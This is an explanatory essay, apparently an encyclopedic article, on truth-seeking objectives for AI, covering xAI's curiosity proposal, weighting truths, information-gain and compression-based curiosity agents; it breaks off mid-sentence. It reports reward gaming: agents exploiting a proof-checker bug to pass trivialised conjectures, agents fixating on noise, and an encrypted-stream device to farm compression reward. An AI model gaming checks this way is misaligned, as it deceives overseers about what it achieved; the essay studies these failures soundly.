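# Weighting which truths matter in an epistemic objective for AI

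## What an objective to seek truth has to specify

An epistemic objective is a goal that rewards an artificial intelligence only for the state of its knowledge. It is an idea from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people would want them to pursue. Most alignment work looks for ways to convey human wishes to a machine. Supporters of an epistemic objective would start from truth instead, which they expect to be easier to specify because facts such as the boiling point of water do not depend on anyone's politics. Elon Musk popularized the idea in 2023, when he founded the AI company xAI around it. The main difficulty is deciding which truths count and how much, since there are endless truths and nearly all of them are trivial, such as the exact weight of a given pebble.

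### Terminal goals and the trouble with choosing one

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For example, a traveller studies a timetable to catch a train, while a timetable enthusiast reads it for pleasure. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any terminal goal, which he calls a final goal. He also argued that very different terminal goals lead to many of the same instrumental ones, such as staying in existence, because these help with almost anything.

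Knowledge is useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) derives this from the observation that an agent can always ignore free information and act as it would have anyway, so the information never takes an option away. The result is close to a theorem I. J. Good published in 1966, which shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Nearly any capable AI will therefore have reasons to learn, and its terminal goal will determine what is worth learning. An AI that wants to cure malaria has reason to study mosquitoes but almost none to weigh pebbles. An AI whose terminal goal is knowledge itself lacks this guide and needs another way to decide what to learn.

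Knowledge is attractive as a terminal goal because designers could then skip value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour or judgements so that an AI can act on it. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), most value-learning approaches handle very capable systems by breaking the evaluation of an agent's behaviour into smaller tasks, and people then combine their verdicts into an overall judgement. In one such scheme, recursive reward modelling, the agent has an incentive to help its human instructor define the goals better. Value learning depends on people knowing what they want, or at least recognising it, and on someone deciding which people to ask.

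Designers also hoped to avoid proxy objectives, measurable stand-ins that an AI optimises instead of what its designers want. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes a recent case. Experimenters set a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. The experimenters wanted proofs, and the proxy was approval by an automated proof checker. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug in the checker that let it rewrite a conjecture into something trivial. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

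*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) generalizes this worry to objectives that score an agent by outcomes. It gives conditions under which almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Under those conditions, specifying a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information, whether designers write it by hand or have a machine learn it from data. An epistemic objective also scores an outcome, what the agent ends up knowing, so its supporters need a reason to think that knowledge is harder to fake than other outcomes.

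### Musk's proposal and its current form

In April 2023 Musk announced a project he called TruthGPT. He thought an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate people, because they are an interesting part of it (Emma Roth, The Verge). By July the project had become xAI, which planned to build an artificial general intelligence whose overarching purpose would be to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). Scott Alexander's critical essay *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes the fuller argument. Musk said a maximally curious AI would be pro-humanity, since humanity is much more interesting than its absence and Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because then "you have to ask whose morality". He also feared that writing a good character into an AI would give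 it the opposite character too. Alexander saw little evidence of such reversals.

If understanding is the AI's terminal goal, and people are unusually rewarding to understand, then preserving people becomes an instrumental goal without anyone having to choose a morality for the AI. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) makes a related scholarly argument based on people's first-hand knowledge of subjective experience. An AI has no direct access to that experience, so an AI that seeks knowledge would have reason to preserve the people who do. It would also have reason to leave them their autonomy, since coercion could destroy the conditions under which they produce knowledge.

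Musk has since stated the idea more loosely. In Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025), he names truth, beauty and curiosity. He gave a much longer version in *Elon Musk* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that understanding the universe requires minds to exist, so an AI with that mission would want more intelligence in the universe, of more kinds and lasting longer. It would also want humanity to continue, because a curious mind would want to see where humanity goes. Patel asked whether people are the most interesting arrangement of atoms. Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks, and said that eliminating them would destroy all the information humanity carries for a minuscule increase in the number of near-identical robots.

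Musk said these were probabilities, not guarantees, and called the mission "the best thing I can think of as a goal". The 2026 version is not purely epistemic. Musk spoke of giving AI the right values and said he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness, which is a value that somebody adds deliberately. He was more confident about proxies. He said engineers will train future systems against reality, and nobody can fool physics because a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about the physics and still deceive people about what it had done.

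The corporate wording is narrower. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, describes Grok as a truth-seeking model in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing defines truth seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence, logic, empirical data and first-principles thinking. This definition sets a standard for method, so a careful survey of the pebbles on a beach would meet it.

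Musk's own argument needs a way to rank truths as well as a method for finding them. Each of the many rocks on Mars has a mass, a position and a chemical composition that an AI could get right. If Earth is nonetheless the better object of study, some truths must count for more than others, and Musk's argument ranks them by how interesting they are. *SupraAD* also relies on a ranking, and concedes that neither people nor AI can measure the weight of the knowledge it values most.

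### The objective as a sum

A formula makes it easier to see what the slogan leaves out. Let Q be a list of questions about the world. For each question q on the list, let K(q) be a score for how well the agent knows the answer, say from 0 for complete ignorance to 1 for certain and correct knowledge. Let w(q) be the importance weight, a number for how much knowing that answer counts. The value of the agent's knowledge is then

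V = Σ w(q) × K(q), summed over every question q in Q.

The formula runs over questions because designers can list a question without knowing its answer. They still have to supply the list of questions, the score and the weights.

An objective to seek truth has to specify which questions it covers, and the list can't be every question there is. In *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, the philosopher Nick Treanor points out that there are at least as many truths as real numbers, because a one-inch line contains that many points and it is true of each that it is a point. This means there is no such thing as a share of all truths, so nobody can come to know a larger one. Counting known truths doesn't work either. Treanor imagines one thinker who believes of each point on such a line that it is a point, and another who believes the same of some line and also knows everything in the *Encyclopaedia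 Britannica*. Both know equally many truths. The sum V also can't be finite unless nearly all truths have a weight of exactly zero, because uncountably many positive numbers always add up to infinity.

A finite list still needs a rule for what counts as one item. Someone who learns that Mark is a bachelor seems to learn that he is male, adult and unmarried, which might be one truth or three. "It is raining" looks like a single truth, but "there is precipitation" is less informative, and Treanor asks whether it should then count as less than one. This matters for V because whoever divides up the questions also decides how much each subject counts, even if every item has equal weight. If a designer splits one question into ten and gives each part the weight of the original, that subject counts ten times as much.

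The list also has to specify which things and times the questions cover. Alexander gives the example of an AI that is curious about everything that exists now, but not about anything that doesn't exist yet. It would look admirably curious in training, but later it might object to people having children, because children would make the world more complicated to understand.

**The score.** William James held that people have two duties in matters of opinion, to know the truth and to avoid error, and that their intellectual lives will differ depending on which they put first. Treanor quotes an illustration by the philosopher Wayne Riggs, in which two inspectors at a widget company have to get working widgets to market and keep defective ones back. Mr Nervous ships one widget all year, and it works. Ms Careless ships 90,000 that work and 10,000 that do not. Suppose each working widget earns one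 point and each defective one loses c points. Ms Careless then scores 90,000 − 10,000c and Mr Nervous scores 1, so she comes out ahead if c is below about 9. The idea of truth doesn't determine how heavily errors should count, so the objective has to specify c. An AI will guess freely if c is low and commit to almost nothing if c is very high.

Real agents hold beliefs with degrees of confidence, and the usual measures of knowledge (Shannon information, compression and predictive accuracy) each score such beliefs differently. These measures may also diverge in practice. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports experiments on language models that divided the lack of truth-seeking into seven failings, including confirmation bias, parroting common wisdom and making claims too vague to test. The experiments yielded promising measures for six of the seven. But training a model on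 one measure seldom improved it on another, and in about half of such tests it didn't help or did harm. Across different system prompts, accuracy at forecasting events showed no correlation with accuracy at academic review. The paper describes the study as stage-setting, and the results are too preliminary to support much, but they don't suggest that a single K is ready to use.

The objective also has to specify whose knowledge K measures. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) that "understand the universe" could mean that humans understand it or that some mind does. He adds that Musk shifts from understanding the world to observing an interesting one. These are different targets because a universe of identical bricks, for example, would be easy to understand but uninteresting to observe.

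A designer may want to leave out the **weights**, which is the same as setting every w(q) to 1, because this seems neutral and avoids having to decide what matters.

### Why equal weights fail

Bostrom imagines a highly intelligent AI whose only terminal goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, an example he chose for its strangeness. An AI with the respectable goal of knowing as many truths as possible could end up doing much the same work.

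Treanor quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa on a random cubic foot of the Sahara, which holds a vast number of facts about how far, and in what direction, one grain of sand lies from another. With n grains there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the cubic foot contains a hundred million grains, there are about five million billion truths about distance alone, and almost nobody has reason to care about any of them.

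Two people spend a year on different inquiries. One measures the distance between a pair of sand grains every minute, eight hours a day, on 250 days, and so learns 120,000 truths. The other works out how an infectious disease passes from person to person and learns a thousand truths in the process. If all truths have equal weight, the sand-measurer does 120 times as well. She has no false beliefs, so a stricter score K would not change this. The disease researcher does better only if the truths about the disease weigh, on average, more than 120 times as much as the truths about sand.

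If an AI plans its own research, equal weights also affect which questions it pursues, which is a more serious problem than a bad ranking at the end of the year. An agent with limited time does best by taking the questions that add most to V per hour of work. With equal weights, those are the questions it can settle with the least work. Trivial questions often take little work, and they never run out. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in another passage that Treanor quotes, observes that any true statement yields infinitely many more if one keeps adding "or" and some further claim. The hard questions, which include many that people most want answered, keep being postponed. Greater ability does not by itself change this, since a more capable agent can also settle more trivial questions in the same time.

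An advantage of equal weights is that they reward truths from which many others follow. Someone who knows the law of gravitation can answer an enormous number of questions about falling bodies, and equal weights give credit for all of those answers, so an agent would have some reason to look for general laws. But the credit depends on the number of answers, regardless of how much those answers matter. Knowing the position of every grain in a cubic foot of sand would earn a lot of credit, because all the distances between the grains follow from it. Knowing which of two unlabelled bottles holds the antidote would earn little, even though a life may depend on it.

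Treanor's own remedy is to assess how closely a thinker's picture of the world resembles the world, instead of counting truths. He argues that some truths contribute more to this resemblance than others. He imagines robots that have to represent in thought the cubic mile around the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador. A robot that pictures the mountain as a millimetre too low does better than one that pictures it covered in mayonnaise instead of ice, although each has infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones. This judgement is hard to reject, and it amounts to weighting truths independently of human interests. But Treanor grants that philosophers have no good theory of the similarity on which it rests.

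Kitcher wants "significant truth", and significance usually means significance to someone. Alexander mentions the possibility that an AI's curiosity might turn out to be a desire for knowledge "weighted for interestingness-to-humans". Such weights would rank facts about sand where most people would rank them. A designer would have to derive the weights from people's choices or stated judgements, so they would be estimates of what people care about.

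## Shannon information: surprise and information gain

A designer who doesn't want to estimate what people care about could try to measure knowledge from probabilities alone, using information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The theory measures the information in an observation by how unlikely the observer thought it was, whatever the observation is about. The designer could use the theory to reward an AI for either surprise or information gain, and the two rewards lead to very different behaviour.

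### Surprisal, entropy and a coin

The surprisal of an observation is log₂ 1/p, where p is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. The unit is the bit. An observation that the agent thought certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, heads on a fair coin has 1 bit, and one particular result out of eight equally likely ones has 3 bits. Entropy is the surprisal to expect on average:

H = Σ p × log₂ 1/p, summed over the possible outcomes.

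Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. An agent's degrees of belief in rival hypotheses are also probabilities, so they have an entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent is. Information gain is the entropy of those beliefs before an observation minus their entropy after it.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and announces the result.

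| Result | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Information gain about the coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Before the toss, the two hypotheses are equally likely and the entropy of the agent's beliefs is 1 bit. Tails proves that the coin is fair, so the entropy falls to zero. Heads raises the probability of a two-headed coin only from 1/2 to 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of entropy.

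The two averages differ by half a bit. There is an even chance that the coin is fair, and the toss of a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy that no knowledge of the coin can remove. The same relation holds for any set of hypotheses:

expected surprisal = expected information gain + average entropy within the hypotheses.

The last term measures only randomness. Once tails comes up, the agent knows the coin is fair, so every further toss has a surprisal of 1 bit and an information gain of zero.

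### Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents

Much of the theory of ideal agents starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent, which no computer could run exactly, that considers every computable hypothesis about its world and maximises a reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that AIXI isn't fully autonomous, because a teacher has to define the rewards. He proposed an agent with no teacher, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that tests such agents in software, says the idea is attractive because knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has fixed the hypotheses and the starting beliefs. An epistemic objective is attractive for the same reason.

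A knowledge-seeking agent begins with a model class, the set of hypotheses about the world among which it can tell. Each hypothesis h gives a probability p(e | h) to every observation e that might follow an action, and the agent has a degree of belief b(h) in each hypothesis. It predicts by averaging:

p(e) = Σ b(h) × p(e | h), summed over the hypotheses.

After observing e, the agent multiplies each b(h) by p(e | h) / p(e). This is Bayes' rule, and it moves belief towards the hypotheses that predicted e better than average. To choose an action, the agent works out what it would probably observe under each plan, how its beliefs would change and how much reward it would collect.

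The Shannon agent's reward for observing e is the surprisal, log₂ 1/p(e). The Kullback-Leibler agent's reward is the information gain, H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after). The second agent takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, which is zero when they are identical. Aslanides derives the reward this agent should expect from an action:

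expected information gain = Σ b(h) × D(h),

where D(h) is the divergence of h's predictions from the agent's average prediction. An action is therefore worth taking to the extent that the agent's hypotheses disagree about its result. If they all predict the same thing, the action is worth nothing, even when what they all predict is a fifty-fifty chance.

If information gain is defined as a fall in entropy, it can be negative for a single observation, even when the agent learns something. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and gives the remaining 10% to the coin landing heads one time in ten. If the coin lands tails, the agent's beliefs move to 50–50 and their entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The agent's reward is −0.53 bits, although it has learned that it was overconfident. An alternative is to measure how far the beliefs moved, using the divergence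 of the new beliefs from the old, which is never negative and here is 0.74 bits. The two measures have the same expected value, so an agent that plans by expected reward makes the same choices under either.

### What the theorems guarantee

In a deterministic world, every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1. The hypotheses themselves contain no entropy, so expected surprisal equals expected information gain, and the Shannon agent seeks knowledge. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, summarise the result that in all deterministic computable worlds, the value of the agent's behaviour converges to the best achievable value, as measured by its own reward.

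Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced the Kullback-Leibler agent for worlds with randomness in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They proved that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. By contrast, according to Leike and Hutter, an agent like AIXI learns how well its own policy does, but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

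Orseau and colleagues also proved that the Kullback-Leibler agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. A trap here is a situation that ends the agent's learning, so this built-in caution protects the agent's ability to learn but gives it no reason to avoid harming anyone else.

These guarantees concern the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. They also assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Even then, some hypotheses can survive any amount of evidence, such as Aslanides's example that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No one can run the ideal agents exactly, but Leike and Hutter proved that a program can approximate them in the weak sense that its successive answers eventually settle on a near-optimal choice, though an observer may never know that they have settled.

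### The noisy television

An untuned television gives a Shannon agent an endless supply of reward because it shows a new random pattern at every moment. Suppose a dispenser is hidden under one of 100 equally likely tiles. Finding it earns the agent log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, but only once. A screen that shows one of 256 equally likely symbols at each step yields 8 bits of surprisal per step for as long as the agent keeps watching.

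The Shannon agent goes wrong because its reward depends only on p(e), which can be low for two reasons. The agent may be unsure which hypothesis is true (epistemic uncertainty), or the true hypothesis may itself make e improbable (aleatoric uncertainty). More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The Kullback-Leibler agent's reward depends on changes in b(h), so it responds only to epistemic uncertainty. When all its hypotheses assign the same probabilities to what a random screen will show, watching the screen changes no belief and brings no reward.

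A random source can still occupy a Kullback-Leibler agent for a while if the agent doesn't yet know how random the source is. An agent unsure how often a coin lands heads learns a little from every toss, but less as the tosses go on. How much it learns depends on the hypotheses it starts with.

### Experiments in a maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran simplified versions of these agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. An agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it observed only which neighbouring tiles were walls and how many points it had just received. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with 75% probability at each step. It looked like an empty tile, so an agent could recognise it only by the points it gave. These points were a reward for ordinary agents but only another observation for the knowledge-seekers.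 The agents planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures for each decision, and the results were averaged over 50 runs.

In his thesis, Aslanides put a noise source next to the starting tile of a similar maze. It produced random observations from a range so large that each was less probable than anything else the agent expected to meet. The Shannon agent stayed and watched the noise, as did the Square agent, a variant whose reward, −p(e), also favours improbable observations but can never rise above zero. The Kullback-Leibler agent ignored the noise and explored the maze.

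Without this artificial bait, the dispenser's irregular payouts were the only source of randomness, and the difference was smaller but still clear. When the agents began uncertain about the content of every tile, the Kullback-Leibler agent had visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles after 200 steps, compared with 86.9% for the Square agent and 72.7% for the Shannon agent. Part of the Shannon agent's shortfall comes from the planning software, which needs an upper limit on reward. Surprisal has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to pick one arbitrarily. The Square agent doesn't have this problem, so the gap between 98.8% and 86.9% is the better estimate of how much chasing improbable observations reduces exploration.

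Aslanides and colleagues describe one run of the Kullback-Leibler agent. By step 36 it had found the dispenser. At step 172 it was ignoring the dispenser and exploring elsewhere, and by step 440 it had discovered over 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, by refining its estimates of what they contained. This run was fairly slow, since in the thesis the same kind of agent passed 90% after 100 steps on average. It still shows how indifferent the agent is to value, because the dispenser was the only thing in the maze that the designers had marked as worth having, and the agent moved on once it had little left to learn there.

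Another of Aslanides's experiments had the opposite result. The agents knew the maze's layout and only had to find the dispenser. Once they found it, only its payouts remained unpredictable, so the Shannon and Square agents stayed beside it. They collected more points than an agent designed to maximise points, whose poor performance Aslanides could not explain. Their scores in this maze would make their goals seem well chosen, but the two agents were only watching noise that happened to come with points.

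### Curiosity rewards since 2018

The ideal agents need to track every hypothesis, which is impossible in a rich environment. Practical systems instead train a neural network to predict the next observation and reward the agent according to the network's errors. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used surprisal as the only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games, and never gave the agents the game score during training. The better of two main versions scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and losing the last life restores the wall. The restored wall was familiar and so earned the agent little reward, which gave it a reason to stay alive.

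Burda and colleagues also gave an agent in a three-dimensional maze control of a television, to show that an agent which can generate randomness can reward itself without making progress. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trace both this problem and its first remedy, rewarding errors that shrink over time, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. Schmidhuber later broadened this remedy into compression progress. Another remedy is to predict only those features of the world that the agent can affect, but this fails if it has a remote control, because the agent can then affect the television.

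Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a test in which the effect of noise is easy to measure. In one half of a 30 by 30 grid, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, every visit produces a new random pattern. As the agent moves around the grid, its network learns to predict the patterns, and they measure the network's error on the fixed half. Their method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain at each cell however long the first network trains. The agent's reward is the first network's current error minus that estimate. These are the results after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

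| What earns the agent reward | Final error on the fixed half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update of the network | 2.94 |
| Nothing (the agent moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above the critic's estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

A network that guessed one half for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agent that sought out prediction error had therefore learned almost nothing about the fixed half, because it spent nearly all its time among the random cells. Rewarding improvement worked much better, but still worse than wandering, because a single update gives a very rough estimate of how much of the error learning can't remove. Adding the critic made up most of the shortfall, and the agent then spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the fixed half, where it could learn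 something. The grid is deliberately simple, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on anything like a video game.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem. Their method rewards the fall in prediction error from one version of the agent's network to the next, and a second network estimates how large the earlier version's error should have been. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but this claim is stronger than their proof supports, because the theorem sets no upper limit on the reward and a small information gain could still earn a large one.

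Hou and colleagues' experiments cover richer worlds. In one, the agent drives a simulated car, and its score is its coverage, the share of possible positions and speeds it visits. The noisy version adds an action that freezes the car and shows random readings. Noise cut the coverage of Hou and colleagues' method from 76.5% to 67.0%, while a method that predicts only what the agent can affect fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Without noise, however, four of the six rival methods had higher coverage than theirs.

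### Learnable trivia

Better estimates of information gain can stop an agent from watching television static, but not from measuring the positions of grains of sand on a beach. Static is worthless to a Kullback-Leibler agent because it is new every time and can't be predicted from past static. The position of a grain of sand is a fixed fact that careful measurement can settle, so an agent that doesn't know it has real epistemic uncertainty and earns full reward for removing it.

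Information gain fixes one defect of counting truths, because it gives an agent no further credit for truths that follow from what it already knows, such as the distances between grains of sand whose positions it has measured. But it also removes the extra credit that counting gives to general laws. If an agent thinks two possible laws are equally likely and that exactly one holds, learning which one is worth 1 bit, whether the law governs one event or a billion.

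The number of bits in an answer also has little to do with its importance. Suppose an agent knows that a pebble weighs less than a kilogram and considers each of the million possible weights, to the nearest milligram, equally likely. Weighing the pebble yields about 20 bits. If the agent thinks a new drug has an even chance of curing a disease, a conclusive trial yields 1 bit. Weighing the pebble to the nearest microgram instead would yield another 10 bits. Measuring answers in bits gives every bit the same weight in the sum V, so a question counts for more when the agent can distinguish more possible answers.

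Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity succeeds in video games because game designers are good at laying out a path that guides a player through the task. The designers had already put interesting things where a curious player would find them. Nobody has done this for a beach, so the success in games may not show that surprise follows human interests more generally.

An agent can ignore irrelevant bits if its designer chooses a learning target, as in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021). The agent then counts only information about that target. For a gambler choosing among slot machines, the target might be the machine with the best average payout, or the first one found within a small margin of the best. One of the paper's algorithms, information-directed sampling, weighs the expected loss in payout against the bits gained about the target. The colour of the machines counts only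 if it helps to predict the payouts. But an agent whose only goal is knowledge has no payouts from which to derive a target, so one bit about a pebble counts as much as one bit about a disease.

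## Compression: rewarding shorter descriptions

Unlike information gain, a measure based on compression gives a law more credit the more events it governs. If an agent records everything it observes and earns reward for finding shorter ways to write that record, a law that covers a billion observations can save a few bits on each of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued that things are interesting because they allow such savings.

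### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string that repeats "01" a million times has a low complexity, because a program of a few dozen characters can print it. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but a short program can calculate them, so their complexity is low too. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have one even ten bits shorter.

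*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure and its limits. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every string. But no general method finds the shortest program, and a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's shows that no one can prove a particular string's complexity to be above a certain threshold, often only a few thousand bits. An agent with a short program for its data therefore usually can't know whether a shorter one exists.

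Observations mix regularity with accident, so it helps to describe them in two parts. The first part is a model H, and the second records whatever the model leaves open. The total length is

L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write the model and P(x | H) is the probability that the model gives to the data x. The second term is the surprisal of the data for someone who believes the model.

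If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a plain list of 1,000 tosses takes 1,000 bits. An agent that notices the bias can write a model in, say, 10 bits and then encode each toss in 0.47 bits on average, for a total of about 479 bits. Memorising the results saves nothing, because a model that lists all 1,000 is itself 1,000 bits long, even though encoding the tosses then takes no further bits.

### Schmidhuber's reward

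The agent that Schmidhuber describes in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) stores its entire history of actions and observations and keeps improving a program that compresses it. The compressor might be a neural network that learns to predict some of the data from the rest. Each time the compressor improves, the agent receives

reward = length of the history under the old compressor − length of the same history under the new one.

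This quantity is compression progress. Both terms cover the same history, since otherwise each new observation would lengthen the record and hide the gain. The agent in the coin example earns 1,000 − 479 = 521 bits when it notices the bias. Every later toss adds about half a bit that no insight can remove, so the agent can earn almost nothing more from the coin.

A dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring to such an agent, because its view of the dark room can't be compressed any further and the noise can't be compressed at all. The reward comes from data with a regularity that the agent can find but hasn't yet. Schmidhuber compares this to choosing a song. A song the listener has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary, so the listener does best with something new that is close enough to familiar music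 to follow. His main scientific example is gravity. Newton's law fits into a short piece of code and greatly shortens the record of falling apples and other objects. Einstein's general relativity saved more bits by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

Rewarding compression progress also excludes a large class of trivial truths. Weighing a pebble may yield 20 bits of information, but the result takes 20 bits to write down and follows no pattern, so the agent saves nothing. The same is mostly true of the positions of sand grains. But important facts can also lack a pattern. Which of two unlabelled bottles holds the antidote takes only 1 bit to write down, and knowing it doesn't shorten any of the agent's records, so learning it earns no reward.

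A reward for compression still favors trivia when the trivia has a pattern. Suppose the agent measures the volume and weight of a million pebbles and records each weight in 20 bits. It then discovers that all the pebbles are the same kind of rock, so it can predict a pebble's weight from its volume well enough to need only 10 more bits to record it. The discovery saves 10 million bits. A discovery about how a disease spreads that saved 20 bits on each of 10,000 patient records would earn 200,000 bits, a fiftieth as much. An agent that plans ahead can widen the gap by measuring more pebbles before it looks for the pattern.

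In 2008 Schmidhuber presented the reward mainly as an aid to agents that have other goals and rarely get feedback on them. He assumed that a better explanation of the past can only help with those goals, and he set aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. Having other goals gives an agent a reason to leave the pebbles alone, which it lacks if compression is its terminal goal.

### The encrypted stream

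Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, he proposed it as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. The entry favours his critic's view and may overstate his ambitions. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reported a theory of curiosity, art and humour and did not mention any claim about morality.

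When the audience asked questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pointed out a much better way to earn the reward than science or art. He retold the exchange in a 2016 talk, transcribed as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. The agent could build a device that picks a secret key at random, encrypts a very regular stream, such as a long run of 1s, and sends out the result. The agent has to store this output bit for bit, because it looks like noise until the device reveals the key.

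Suppose the key is 128 bits long and the stream fills a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Once the agent has the key, it can replace the record with the key, a short decryption program and an instruction to write 8 trillion 1s. It collects a reward of nearly 8 trillion bits and can start again with a new key. It has learned only 128 random bits and that a machine it built writes 1s. The device has to pick the key, because if the agent picked it, the key would already be in the agent's records.

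An agent that finds white noise boring would still want this device, because the encrypted stream becomes compressible all at once. The stream fits Schmidhuber's description of interesting data exactly, since it has a regularity the agent didn't know. Yudkowsky argued that people who propose such goals think of activities they already like and miss strange options that score higher. A designer might respond by withholding reward for any data the agent arranged to receive, but that would also remove the reward for experiments.

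*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk raised in the same year. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. The agent stores 2ⁿ bits generated from an n-bit seed, and then looks up the seed. The number of bits saved grows without limit as n increases.

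Looks found that the trick's success depends mainly on how the agent's score treats computing time. If the score ignores computing time, learning the seed saves nothing, because the agent can get a description of about n bits without it. It stores a stretch from the start of the sequence, about as long as the seed, and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces that stretch. If the score adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the description, the search adds slightly more to the total than using the seed directly, so learning the seed saves about log n bits. But the search takes around n × 2ⁿ steps, far too many for any computer if n is 128. An agent that can't run the search has to store the whole sequence, and learning the seed then saves nearly all of that length.

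| Computing time | Description before learning the seed (bits) | Description afterwards (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | about n | about n | about 0 |
| Charged by its logarithm | about n + log n | about n | about log n |
| Too short for the search | about 2ⁿ | about n | about 2ⁿ |

Schmidhuber intended the reward for agents with limited computing power, so the last row is the one that matters in practice. If a designer ignored computing time when scoring descriptions, the agent would get almost no credit for anything it worked out by reasoning. A short program that runs through all possible proofs will eventually print every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent that proved a famous conjecture would barely shorten its description. Weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, as Looks prefers, requires someone to say what is important.

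### Logical depth

Other measures separate the structure in data from the randomness without reference to what matters to anyone. Charles Bennett's logical depth, introduced in 1988, is the time a nearly shortest program takes to produce a string. A run of 1s is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out. A deep string takes a long time to compute even from its shortest program. An example is a list recording which of a great many logical formulas can be made true by some choice of "true" and "false" for their variables.

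The output of Yudkowsky's device is shallow, since a short program that contains the key produces it quickly. Rewarding logical depth would therefore give an agent no reason to build the device, but it would give the agent a reason to run long calculations on any subject. The answers to a million arbitrary logic puzzles can be deeper than the explanation of a disease.

Finzi and colleagues instead object that logical depth and related measures leave out the limits on an observer's computing power. They illustrate this with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. Both the rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method are simple to describe, so by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet what it learned takes up megabytes. No real player could derive all of it from the rules, though an observer with unlimited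 computing power could.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues' own measure is epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It starts from the two-part description and adds a time limit T. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, let P* be the one that minimises

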